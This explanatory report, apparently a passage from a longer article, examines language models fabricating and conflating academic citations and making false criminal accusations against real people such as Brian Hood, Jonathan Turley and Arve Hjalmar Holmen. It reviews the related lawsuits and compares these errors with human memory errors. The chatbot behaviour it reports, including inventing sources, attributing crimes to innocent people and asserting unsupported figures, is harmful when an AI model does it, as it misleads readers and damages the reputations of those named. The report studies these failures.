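Models can also merge famous papers. GPT-4.1 credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Goodfellow's team published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. The invented reference combines the 2014 paper's title, the 2020 paper's journal, and a subtitle that sounds like it came from a survey of the field.

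### Which fields a model gets right

Niimi checked 100 references from GPT-4.1, five on each of 20 computer science topics. Of these, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched nothing. Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the paper's citation count, which Niimi used as a rough measure of how often the paper appeared in the training text. The improvement was steepest at around 90 citations, and references became nearly perfect at about 1,250.

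Titles and first authors improved first as citation counts rose. The full author list and the journal were rarely right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, probably because people seldom give those details when they discuss a paper online. The accuracy of the year showed no relationship with citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from when the topic was most active. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for recent papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. All four references in Niimi's detailed error analysis are wrongly dated 2023.

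*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, covering about 108,000 references from nine openly released models. When asked for 15 references at a time, the best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights, got every field right in 8% of them. It gave the correct authors in 13%, the correct journal or conference in 39%, and the correct title in 40%. Every model did worse on authors than on titles or publication venues. Asking for fewer references helped a little, and the citation style made no difference.

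Qwen's DOIs counted as correct 54% of the time, more often than its titles. But the researchers' check began by looking up the DOI, so it may have accepted some working DOIs that belonged to a different paper.

Chen and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each field of a reference to detect errors from Qwen's internal activity. The probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the fields they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, where 0.5 is chance. This fits the idea that a reference can go wrong one field at a time, with no general internal sign that the whole reference is false. But a list of surnames and a year are very different kinds of text, so a probe trained on one might fail on the other even if the errors had a common cause.

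### From a wrong page number to an invented paper

Faulty references range from garbled versions of real papers to invented ones, with no obvious gap between the two. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list examples from a leading AI conference. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe others from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Together with Niimi's examples, these cover most of the range.

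| What is wrong | Example | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the page, volume or DOI | A real paper with the wrong page numbers | Distortion |
| Year and journal | A 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation, dated 2023 and moved to another publication | Distortion |
| Wording of the title | "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which has the right authors and conference but a much shorter title than the real paper | Distortion |
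| Nearly all the authors | "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding", with one correct surname | Distortion |
| Title and authors from different papers | "DeepFM", credited to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, with the conference and year of a paper they did write | Fabrication |
| The title names no work, but other parts are real | The RFM paper | Fabrication |
| Every part | An article by J. Smith and A. Patel in the "International Journal of Financial Technology", which does not exist | Fabrication |

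A reference can reasonably be called invented, rather than distorted, when it no longer leads to one particular work. The title matters most, as it did with the dissertations that chatbots invented for Kalai. A reference is distorted if its title, perhaps slightly misworded, belongs to a real work and the other fields do not point to a different one. The "DeepFM" reference is invented because it combines two real papers, taking its title from one and its authors (Kingma and Ba), year and conference from the other.

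Researchers define invented references differently, which makes their rates hard to compare. Niimi judged whether a reference was real mainly by whether its title matched a real paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, counted a reference as hallucinated if all its authors were wrong, even when the title, venue and DOI were real. It confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references were hallucinated.

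### Fabricated references at NeurIPS 2025

GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and Shmatko and colleagues published 100 of the fabricated references it found. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted them into five categories, giving each reference a primary category for its most obvious fault and a secondary one for another fault.

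| Category | Meaning | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | No overlap with any real work | 66% | 1% |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details mixed | 27% | 3% |
| Identifier hijacking | A valid DOI, link or preprint number that belongs to another paper | 4% | 29% |
| Placeholder hallucination | Unfilled text such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2% | 4% |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that names no real work | 1% | 63% |

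Ansari concludes that models mostly invent references instead of corrupting real ones. The 66% labelled "total fabrication" is weak support for this, because Ansari applies the label more loosely than its definition allows. The main examples name real journals and conferences, such as *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. GPTZero's method is also more likely to catch inventions, since it flags references that its software cannot find online and leaves out mistakes that a person might plausibly make.

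It can be hard to tell whether a reference is entirely invented. One conference paper cited "Mineclip", by Mehdi Azabou and others, with a preprint number that led to an unrelated paper. Ansari presents the reference as a total fabrication with a hijacked identifier. The researchers who cited it later told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view". The false reference had kept the real paper's first author, Azabou, and the first four letters of its title. Without that correction, nobody could have been sure that the reference was based on a real paper.

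Ansari also reports that every reference had more than one fault. This is largely a result of the procedure, which assigned each reference a secondary category. One person classified all the references, and Ansari acknowledges that the boundary between total fabrication and partial corruption can be ambiguous.

The individual cases are better evidence than the percentages that invented references are assembled from real parts. In one invented reference, the author list mostly matches one paper on neural networks, the title belongs to a second, and the preprint number belongs to a third.

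### How often models invent references

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues tested GPT-4o in June 2025 for their paper *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2025). They asked it for two literature reviews on each of three disorders, one general and one on digital treatments, and it produced 176 references. They searched several databases for each reference and counted it as real only if a publication closely matched both its title and its authors.

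In one study, 35 of 176 references (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45.4%) contained errors, so only 44% of the total were fully correct. Results were worse for the less familiar disorders.

| Disorder | Fabricated | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 6% | 64% |
| Binge eating disorder | 28% | 60% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 29% | 29% |

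A narrower question did not always increase fabrication. The fabrication rate for binge eating disorder was higher in the specialised review than in the general one (46% against 17%), but for body dysmorphic disorder it was lower (24% against 32%). With one review per condition, these differences may partly reflect chance.

Among the real references, DOIs were wrong most often (38%), followed by volume and page numbers (both about 30%). Author lists were wrong in only 15%, but Linardon and colleagues had already excluded references whose authors did not closely match. Their figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the results of Chen and colleagues, who scored every reference, including invented ones, and found authors to be the weakest field.

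Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references, 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so a reader who only checked that those links opened would have found nothing wrong.

GhostCite tested more models on a harder task. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of 10 to 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. They counted a reference as invalid if their searches found no title at least 90% similar to its own. DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, 14%, and Tencent's small Hunyuan model had the highest, 95%. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

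The average rate of invented references across models ranged from 29% for research on language processing to 80% for research on digital libraries. It also rose with the date of the supposed paper, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. This is expected, since the models had seen little or no text about the newest papers. When the researchers repeated their requests, real references recurred more consistently than invented ones, which suggests that many of the inventions were guesses.

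Neither study measures how often models invent references in ordinary use. A model asked for 30 papers in a narrow field runs out of ones it has learned well, and some of GhostCite's failures came from the prompt. In one area, for example, Grok 4 mostly combined parts of the example papers it had been shown. GhostCite also checked only titles, so it would accept a reference with a real title and invented authors. Neither study tested models from 2026.

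The results suggest that fabrication has been common since chatbots appeared. In 2023, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* reviewed six early studies, in which 51% of 732 references were fabricated.

### An audit of 111 million references

It is hard to measure how many invented references from language models reach real papers, because people also make mistakes. Xu and colleagues found a reference to "Heimdallr", supposedly a 2021 conference paper, in a security paper from 2022. The 2021 proceedings contain no such paper, but ChatGPT did not come out until the end of 2022. An untraceable title alone therefore does not show that a language model produced it.

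Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, dealt with this by measuring a change over time. Their audit, released in May 2026, covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It had four steps:

1. They searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work, allowing for small differences in spelling and format. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. They used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and to repair titles that their software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched.
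3. They looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.
4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use.

The last step separates inventions from ordinary errors. The share of titles with no match was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated that level as the normal rate of typing mistakes, obscure sources and software failures. They attributed only the later excess to language models. If 1% of titles had no match before and 1.4% had none afterwards, the estimate would be 0.4%. The method estimates the total but does not identify which references are invented.

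| Collection | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published medical and biological papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data ended in August, so Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends continued to December and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, for which they analysed a 10% sample of papers.

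They consider the estimate conservative, partly because a real title with false authors counts as a match. But it assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched share after 2022. Indexes may have been slower to include the newest works, which recent papers cite most, though the Google Scholar search should have reduced that problem.

Studies that confirmed each case by hand found far fewer invented references. *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations* (Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin, 2026) found eight fabrications among 127,063 references in papers from 2023. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of the 2025 conference papers they checked. At about 39 references a paper, that is roughly one reference in 2,000, compared with one in 256 for arXiv in the larger audit. Selective conferences probably attract more careful authors than a preprint server, but the gap is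 also a reason to treat 146,932 as an estimate with a wide margin of error.

The studies all show that the problem grew. Xu and colleagues' figure of 1.61% is up from an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting.

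In the large audit, invented references were most common in social science and computer science, and in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. Authors who worked alone or in small teams had higher rates, as did those with few earlier publications. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points.

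The names in these references also seem to mix real and invented parts. They were 22% less likely than the names in real references to match an actual researcher. The researchers who did match had published 69% more papers than researchers named in comparable real references. If a model fills the author field with names it associates with a topic, prominent people are the most likely to appear.

### How a ghost reference comes to look real

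A reference to a work that cannot be traced is often called a ghost reference. Once a published paper includes one, other people and programs can mistake it for evidence that the work exists. The librarian aarontay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how this can happen:

1. Google Scholar reads the paper's list of references and finds one that matches nothing in its index.
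2. It may then create an entry marked "[CITATION]", with a title and authors but no text behind it.
3. Other researchers find the entry, or copy the reference from the first paper, and cite it themselves. The entry's citation count rises, which makes it look more established.
4. A chatbot with web search finds a page that cites the work and reports that the work is real.

One ghost reference had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When aarontay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, ChatGPT asserted that the paper existed and linked to a journal page that only cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake, but only by finding a social media post in which the supposed authors had exposed it. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, so the reference may have begun as a human mistake, but aarontay doubts those dates because the papers were so poor.

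Copying alone can spread an error widely. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper, "AugMix", in 16 papers, and Google Scholar showed 220 citations to that version. They traced the error to a website that hosts conference papers, where the "cite" button returned the wrong title. In their survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-made references without checking them.

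According to aarontay, some indexes, such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to show only references that match a work they hold. If their matching is too loose, though, they may link a ghost reference to a real paper with a similar title, which adds a false citation to that paper's count.

Ghost references also become harder to measure as they spread. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so their audit would miss the most widely cited ghost references. But they found that entries with citations and no traceable publication had become more common since 2024.

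Future models might also learn ghost references from their training text, just as some models may have picked up nonexistent package names from real code. Ansari suggests that one of the NeurIPS references arose this way, because the same false reference appeared in an earlier preprint. But the preprint seems to be an earlier version of the same paper in which GPTZero found the reference, so its authors may have carried it over. In aarontay's view, ghost references are still too rare in training text to have much influence, and a good test would be whether models produce well-known older ghost references more often than chance would predict.

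## False accusations against real people

A half-invented statement can pair a living person's real name with a crime that person did not commit. In the MacIsaac and Battle lawsuits, search summaries apparently attributed one man's record to another with a similar name. In other cases, a model seems to have confused a person's role in a real scandal or made up the misconduct.

Nobody has traced how any of these accusations arose inside the model that produced it. Any explanation is therefore an inference from the false text, the person's real history and any pages the model cited. The cases came to light because someone noticed and complained, so they can't show which kind of error is most common.

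### A whistleblower and a court reporter

In 2023 ChatGPT said that Brian Hood, then the mayor of an Australian shire, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had worked at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank that was involved in a real bribery scandal, but he was the whistleblower, and prosecutors never charged him. His lawyers threatened what would have been the first defamation suit over ChatGPT's output, but he did not sue.

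In 2024, the journalist Martin Bernklau looked himself up in Microsoft's Copilot, which falsely described him as a child abuser and an escapee from a psychiatric hospital. He had reported on such cases during his many years covering trials in south-western Germany. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to bring charges because no person had written the statements.

Both errors look like conflations, in which the model attached a defendant's acts to someone else in the same story. A court reporter's name often appears beside crimes, and only a few words, such as a byline, distinguish his role from the defendant's. Most people named in news about a bribery case are suspects, so the model may have replaced a rarer role with this common one, as in the overshadowing experiments.

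The two errors probably had different causes. Most ChatGPT users had no web search in early 2023, so its answer about Hood probably came from its weights. Copilot searches the web, so it may have retrieved Bernklau's own articles and misread them.

### Invented misconduct

Also in 2023, the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools, with quotations from newspapers. One answer named Jonathan Turley, a professor at George Washington University. It claimed he had harassed a student on a class trip to Alaska and cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article. The article does not exist, the trip never took place, and the answer put Turley at the wrong university.

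The request probably contributed to the error because it assumed that examples existed. Unless the model abstained, it had to supply a name, an event and an article. Turley is a prominent law professor, which makes his name a likely choice, much as prominent researchers appear in invented references. Turley responded with a newspaper column, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then cited that column among its sources when it repeated the accusation.

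According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) shows that the lawsuit was real. The model invented the accusation, so this is a fabrication, like the false claim that Marie Curie was arrested.

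Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in 2020, and that he had received 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) reproduced the answer in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. But he is from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to a real one.

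Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives for a real murderer whom ChatGPT might have confused with the man, but found no such case. The model may have learned the story's true details about the family, picked them up from earlier messages, or guessed them. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that nobody can rule out the influence of earlier prompts without the full chat history. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

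A lucky guess is more plausible than it seems, because Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and people are more likely to report a false story that happens to match their own lives.

### The 22 statements about Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google for defamation in Delaware in October 2025. On 24 July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the suit, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling establishes none of them. Google did not contend that the statements about Starbuck were true.

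Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools produced 22 defamatory statements between 14 August and 17 October 2025.

| Subject | Alleged statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 9 | At least eight women had accused him |
| Abuse, neglect or stalking | 4 | His ex-wife was among the women who had accused him of stalking |
| Criminal record | 4 | He shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment |
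| The riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 | 4 | He was involved in it |
| Military service | 1 | He falsely claimed to have served |

Two of the statements mention an ex-wife who, according to the complaint, does not exist. Starbuck also alleges that the tools made up their sources. *Podcaster and Filmmaker Robby Starbuck Sues Google*, an announcement by his lawyers at Dhillon Law Group, mentions links to articles that do not exist.

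The alleged accusations of sexual misconduct involve, among other settings, a youth group, the adult film industry and the music industry. This variety suggests new guesses each time. The claim about the Capitol riot is more consistent and may come from news reports about an earlier lawsuit. According to Claims Journal, Starbuck had sued Meta six months earlier because its chatbot made the same false claim, a case he later dropped. Reports about that suit would have mentioned him in connection with the riot. However, the opinion does not include the prompts, which may have been leading questions.

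Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, or shown any damage or sufficient fault by anyone at Google. Adams rejected all three arguments because Delaware requires only that a claim could possibly succeed. Two unnamed people had allegedly asked Starbuck about accusations they got from Google's tools, which was enough to suggest that others had received them. His fear of an attack on his family counted as damage under the law of either state that might apply.

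Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the chatbot unreliable and then rely on its output. Adams replied that the number might be correct, so she could not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The statement is weak evidence because a model can generate a precise number of users the same way it generates a stranger's birthday, and the opinion describes no evidence that the chatbot had access to Google's records.

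PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying in October 2025 that the claims in Starbuck's lawsuit mostly concerned errors that the company had addressed in 2023, made by its earlier chatbot, Bard. But all 22 statements in the suit date from 2025. The July ruling allows Starbuck to seek evidence from Google but does not decide whether Google defamed him.

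### Other companies' conduct in a Google summary

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) for a search about the German online shop Verlagshaus24. The search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and linked the shop's owner and a subsidiary, both publishing companies, to subscription traps. Six days later, another overview also claimed that the owner billed people for "Premium Gold Packages" after telephone calls that never took place. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

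The central error was confusing one company with another. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the connection as fabricated, which is accurate in the everyday sense, but the model seems to have attached real complaints about one company to another. The published judgment omits the other companies' names, so it is unclear whether a similar name caused the mix-up. Google's later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm, which fits that explanation.

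Some of the other statements may not have been the model's errors. Google pointed to reviews in which customers complained that they had paid for subscriptions and not received them. Because the statements damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to prove them, and the court held that unverified reviews were not enough. A model could therefore summarise such reviews accurately and still produce a statement that a court treats as untrue.

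German courts usually hold a search engine liable for the pages it lists only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated the overviews as Google's own statements, partly because they were in Google's words and partly because they made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The publishers could not sue the owners of those pages over claims they had never made, but if an overview accurately repeats a defamatory page, the victim may be able to sue whoever wrote the page.

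Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, regards the falsehood as ordinary and the theory of liability as unusual. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

### Whether a reader would believe it

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the suit brought by Walters, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's false summary as fact. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the journalist already knew about the lawsuit ChatGPT was summarizing and had seen it make mistakes before. Within an hour and a half of further research, he knew that the summary was false.

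Google argued before the Munich court that users know they should check the links. The court replied that an overview makes sense on its own and gives no hint that it may be unreliable, so users normally have no reason to check it. It compared such users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper.

In Delaware, Google argued that its warnings about accuracy meant no reasonable person would rely on the statements. Adams left that question for later, because she had no evidence of which warnings users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement.

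A sceptical reader who looks for the article cited against Turley will find nothing, but one who looks up Hood and the bribery scandal will find real reports that mention both, and may take them as confirmation if they read hastily. A test based on reasonable readers might therefore favour a company whose model invents an accusation over one whose model reverses a real person's role. The rulings on Walters, Starbuck and the publishers do not address a reversed role.

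### What the company knew

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is hard to prove for an invented accusation, because the accusation may not exist anywhere until the model generates it.

Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could hallucinate and still marketed it as a research tool. The court rejected this argument because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, reports that the court also found no negligence and no recoverable damages.

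Starbuck's argument differs because he alleges that he warned Google. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, after Bard linked him to a white supremacist. He also wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Google objected that he had not described the letters' contents in his complaint, and that he had sent them to its lawyers rather than to the people responsible for its AI. Adams held that the letters might have identified the same statements and reached the right people, which was enough to let the case continue.

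The content of those letters could matter a great deal later, because companies can generally foresee a recurring error better than a new one. A company warned about one invented assault would not know from that warning that its model will next invent a shooting. But the Capitol claim allegedly came up four times, so if the letters mentioned it, Google would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected it.

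Adams also counted the allegedly fabricated sources in Starbuck's favour, since courts have treated fabrication as evidence of malice. That inference is less convincing for a language model than for a journalist, because a journalist who makes up a source knows it, while a model's developers may never have seen the source it invents. Starbuck will eventually have to prove malice by the people at Google who were responsible for the statements. He also cites the chatbot's alleged admission that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him, but the chatbot could have invented that claim.

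The publishers in Munich did not have to prove what Google knew, because liability for this kind of injunction does not depend on fault, according to the official German text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026). They sought only an order to stop the statements, while Starbuck also wants damages.

### Whether deletion is enough

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies that process personal data to take every reasonable step to ensure that inaccurate data "are erased or rectified without delay", whether or not the error harms anyone's reputation. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the Munich court could not apply it, but Holmen's complaint relies on it. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false answer and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about Holmen, and it also suggested a fine.

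This duty is easiest to apply to a database, where someone can find a false entry and remove it. A saved chat is a record of that kind, but deleting it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If ChatGPT was guessing about Holmen, the weights may contain no false fact about him to erase. Removing any true facts it had learned about him would not stop it from guessing. A developer could come closer to rectifying the error about Hood, because his real role in the scandal could replace the false one.

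A company can also prevent its model from mentioning someone at all. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood" or "Jonathan Turley". A block like this prevents false accusations, but also true statements about the man and about anyone who shares his name. For a private person like Holmen, training the model to reply that it does not know who he is would be less drastic.

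False statements can also come back after they disappear. Google told the Munich court that it had revised its system and the disputed overviews no longer appeared. The court still granted the injunction, because the overviews varied and the old statements might return. A similar text had appeared on 10 February, eight days after the publishers' first complaint. To avoid the order, Google would have had to make a binding promise with a penalty for breaking it.

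noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story about Holmen now that it can search the web. Regulators have yet to decide whether OpenAI must do more. The case was still pending in about November 2026, according to noyb's page on it, and Ireland's data protection authority has taken the lead. noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales and had no real control over the model.

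## Comparison with errors of human memory

People also blame crimes on the wrong person. A rape victim gave a detailed description of her attacker that fitted Donald Thomson, a psychologist who studied memory. Thomson was giving a live television interview at the time of the attack, and the victim had been watching it just beforehand. She remembered his face correctly but associated it with the wrong event, much as Copilot put the court reporter Martin Bernklau in the wrong role.

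*The Seven Sins of Memory* (Schacter, 1999) recounts the case and sorts the failures of human memory into seven "sins". Three are kinds of forgetting: transience (memories fade with time), absent-mindedness (a person pays too little attention) and blocking (a stored memory is temporarily inaccessible). Misattribution is assigning a memory to the wrong source. Suggestibility is the tendency to absorb other people's hints into a memory, and bias is the reshaping of a memory to fit present beliefs. Persistence is the inability to forget.

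Psychologists have long disputed whether people forget because they lose the stored memory or because they cannot retrieve it. Researchers ask the same question about wrong answers from language models. Schacter thinks that both happen in people. Hints often bring back memories that seemed lost, but a memory may still be stored even if no hint brings it back. The same is true of facts in tests of language models.

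### Judging where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposed a framework in which people judge where a memory came from by its qualities. According to Loterre, an online scientific thesaurus, they attribute a memory to a real event if it is rich in sights, places, times and feelings, and to imagination if it contains more traces of their own thinking. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* gives the example of a patient who has to repeat the words "rabbit", "watch" and "truck". He remembers the first two, but "bicycle" comes to mind for the third, and after some hesitation he decides that the examiner said "bicycle".

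A model's weights contain no such clues. Training on a document changes the weights without recording which document caused the change, so Ravichander and colleagues had to search the training text for possible sources of errors. A model can learn that a certain newspaper reported something, but it can get that fact wrong like any other. Text in the prompt is different because the model can still read it.

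One kind of misattribution closely resembles an error by Claude. Schacter describes an experiment in which the psychologist Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of names, some famous and some unknown, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. A day later, the participants often judged the unknown names to be famous. They hardly ever did so right after reading the list, when they could still remember where they had seen the names. Familiarity seems to have caused the same kind of error when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. The participants could correct their error by remembering the list, but the model had no equivalent record to check.

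### Recombined memories

People sometimes make memory errors that join parts of separate memories. *Memory-conjunction errors* (Reinitz, Lammers and Cochran, 1992) gives the example of a man who has just met a Mr Gillcrest and a Mr Rosemond and calls one of them "Mr Rosecrest". In the paper's first experiment, 48 students memorised 24 two-syllable nonsense words, spent 15 minutes on another task and then circled the words they recognised. They circled 93% of the words they had studied and 33% of new words that combined syllables from two studied words. They circled new words with only one studied syllable less than a third as often as the recombined words.

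People made the same kind of error when they had to produce the sentences themselves. Another 24 students studied 18 sentences like "The lawyer saw the bear" and wrote down all they could recall. Thirteen students joined nouns from different sentences, making about 19 such errors in total. Only three errors in the whole experiment combined a studied noun with one that had not been on the list.

People also sometimes accept false events that combine details from their own memories. *Factors that influence the generation of autobiographical memory conjunction errors* (Devitt, Monk-Fromont and colleagues, 2015) describes two earlier studies that mixed details from different entries in people's diaries. In one, participants accepted 15.3% of 190 false events six weeks after finishing their diaries. In the other, they at least partly accepted 13.2% of 491 false events after about 13 years. In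 Devitt and colleagues' own experiments, people were more likely to accept an event with one changed detail than one assembled from three different memories. Briefly imagining the false event also made them more likely to accept it.

Conflation is the human error that most closely matches a model error. It combines real parts into a false whole, as in "Mr Rosecrest". Reinitz and colleagues suggested that a student who had read about the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Morton might pick "Lofton" in a multiple-choice test. The same kind of name could appear in a chimeric reference.

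The match is looser for chimeric references as a whole, since these often contain material with no traceable origin, such as two of the RFM paper's four authors. The students almost never added anything new, but they had a short list to draw on and could leave a line blank, whereas a model has learned thousands of plausible surnames and must fill the author field unless it abstains.

Reinitz and colleagues also warned 24 other students that some words on the test would recombine studied syllables. These students circled only 19% of the recombined words, but they also circled fewer of the words they had studied (84%). The warning made them more reluctant to circle anything, without making them noticeably better at telling the two apart. Caution can similarly reduce the number of correct answers a model gives, as Llama 3.1 8B's many refusals in HalluLens showed.

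### Words that were never on the list

In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott task, people study a list of related words such as "candy", "sour", "sugar" and "bitter". The list leaves out the word that links them, in this case "sweet". In a 1995 study that Schacter summarises, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott found that participants later claimed to recognise 65% to 80% of these missing words, about as often as they recognised words they had studied. They were equally confident about both.

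One explanation is that people remember the gist of the list, which the missing word fits. Patients with amnesia make this error less often than healthy people, as one would expect if they retain less of the gist. The list can therefore mislead people only if they learn something from it. Similarly, overshadowing in models can occur only after the model has learned the common answer that displaces the rare one.

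### Memory tests on language models

Two groups have given this task to language models. De Langis, Park and colleagues (*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, 2025) put 12 word lists in the prompts of six openly released models, then asked about one word at a time, using 30 variations of the prompt. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, 2025) ran an eight-list version on GPT-4.1. The table gives the share of words that each model wrongly identified as being on the lists.

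| | Missing linking words | Other new words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |

De Langis and colleagues use a figure of 70% for how often people wrongly accept the missing words. Three of the models made this error much less often, and the larger open models almost never made it. Qwen2 7B was inaccurate in general, accepting about a third of the new words whether or not they were related to a list. Two other small open models that Cao and colleagues tested rejected every missing word.

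These results are weak evidence about how models remember facts, because the lists were still in the prompt when the model was asked about them. This is like testing people with the list in front of them. A fair test would train a model on the lists and then ask about them without including them in the prompt. The fine-tuning experiments on overshadowing come closer to that than either of these studies.

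Cao and colleagues also tested recombined pairs, which match an object from one listed pair with a place from another. They gave GPT-4.1 a long list of invented objects in invented places, then asked whether particular pairs had been on it. When each object and place belonged to one pair, the model accepted 16.9% of the recombined pairs. When each belonged to 20 pairs, it accepted 52.5%, although it still recognised about 99% of the pairs that were on the list. In a 1983 experiment with people, the error rate also rose, from 9% to 22%, as that number went from one to four.

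The figure of 52.5% is doubtful. Cao and colleagues describe using 20 objects and 20 places at each level, and linking every object to 20 places would use up all 400 possible pairs, leaving no false combinations to test. But the rise began when each object had three places and most possible pairs were still unused. In a smaller test with 32 sentences that placed people in locations, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5% when each name appeared twice instead of once. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to become worse at rejecting false combinations as their parts become more familiar, even with the true list in its prompt.

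### Blocking and recall failure

People with a name on the tip of their tongue are sure they know it and may be able to give its first letter. According to studies that Schacter reviews, they recall about half of these names within a minute or so. In one diary study, a related but wrong word kept coming to mind in more than half of the cases, and the researchers named these words "ugly sisters", after Cinderella's.

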